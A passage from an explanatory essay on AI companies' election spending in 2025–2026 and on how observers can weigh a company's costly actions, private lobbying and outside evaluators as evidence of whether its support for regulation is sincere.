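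The companies and their investors have put far more into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. It supports candidates who favour a single, light national standard over state laws. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own super PACs, which focus on state elections.

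Brockman donated in a personal capacity, but he co-wrote OpenAI's November 2026 essay on keeping people in control of superintelligence. Someone judging OpenAI's real position could reasonably give his money more weight than the essay.

Anthropic financed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who want AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Leading the Future's 2025 total was about six times as large, although Public First Action also has other donors. This split undermines the idea that the industry is united in wanting regulation to protect itself, since most of the money has gone to candidates who favour lighter rules. Anthropic could still be paying for a law that would suit it in particular.

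Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. Before anyone had voted, other state legislators could see that sponsoring a frontier AI bill might make them targets too.

Neither side won all its early contests. In the North Carolina Democratic primaries in March 2026, a super PAC linked to Public First Action supported Representative Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly. Two weeks later in Illinois, an affiliate of Leading the Future supported Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

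The November general election is poor evidence of whose spending affected the results. Democrats gained seats across the country and took six more governorships, according to Lau and colleagues, so many candidates would have won or lost regardless of what the AI groups spent. Super PACs also tend to support likely winners, which improves their record without showing that they changed a result. Many of the groups' advertisements were about subjects other than AI, so a victory does not show that voters agreed with the donors about AI.

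### Telling sincerity from self-interest

An action is good evidence of sincerity if a sincere company would take it and a purely self-interested one would not. In terms of probability,

new odds = old odds × P(action if sincere) ÷ P(action if self-interested).

Actions that lose a company business should count for more than essays as evidence that it is sincere. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an observer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a company is sincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 60% of self-interested ones might make a general call for regulation, such a call raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1. If 50% of sincere companies and 10% of self-interested ones might accept a delay that loses customers to a rival, such a delay on its own raises the odds to 5 to 1.

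By this standard, Anthropic's delay is moderately good evidence. It is a weaker signal because a reputation for caution also helps the company hire better researchers. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic extended the delay beyond January while Google continued to release models, or if it supported a rule that burdened it more than its competitors.

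People can also test a company's public statements against its private lobbying. After a freedom of information request made OpenAI's paper to European officials public, people could compare the company's private requests with its chief executive's speeches. The American freedom of information law does not cover Congress, so the letters and draft bills that companies send its members often stay private unless someone leaks them. If Congress published every draft text that a company gave its members, voters could make the same comparison for each bill.

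Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence of a company's motives. OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of them, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. A self-interested company could invite evaluators, show them little and advertise their presence. It would be much less likely to let them publish a finding that delayed a profitable model if it couldn't edit their report or end their access.
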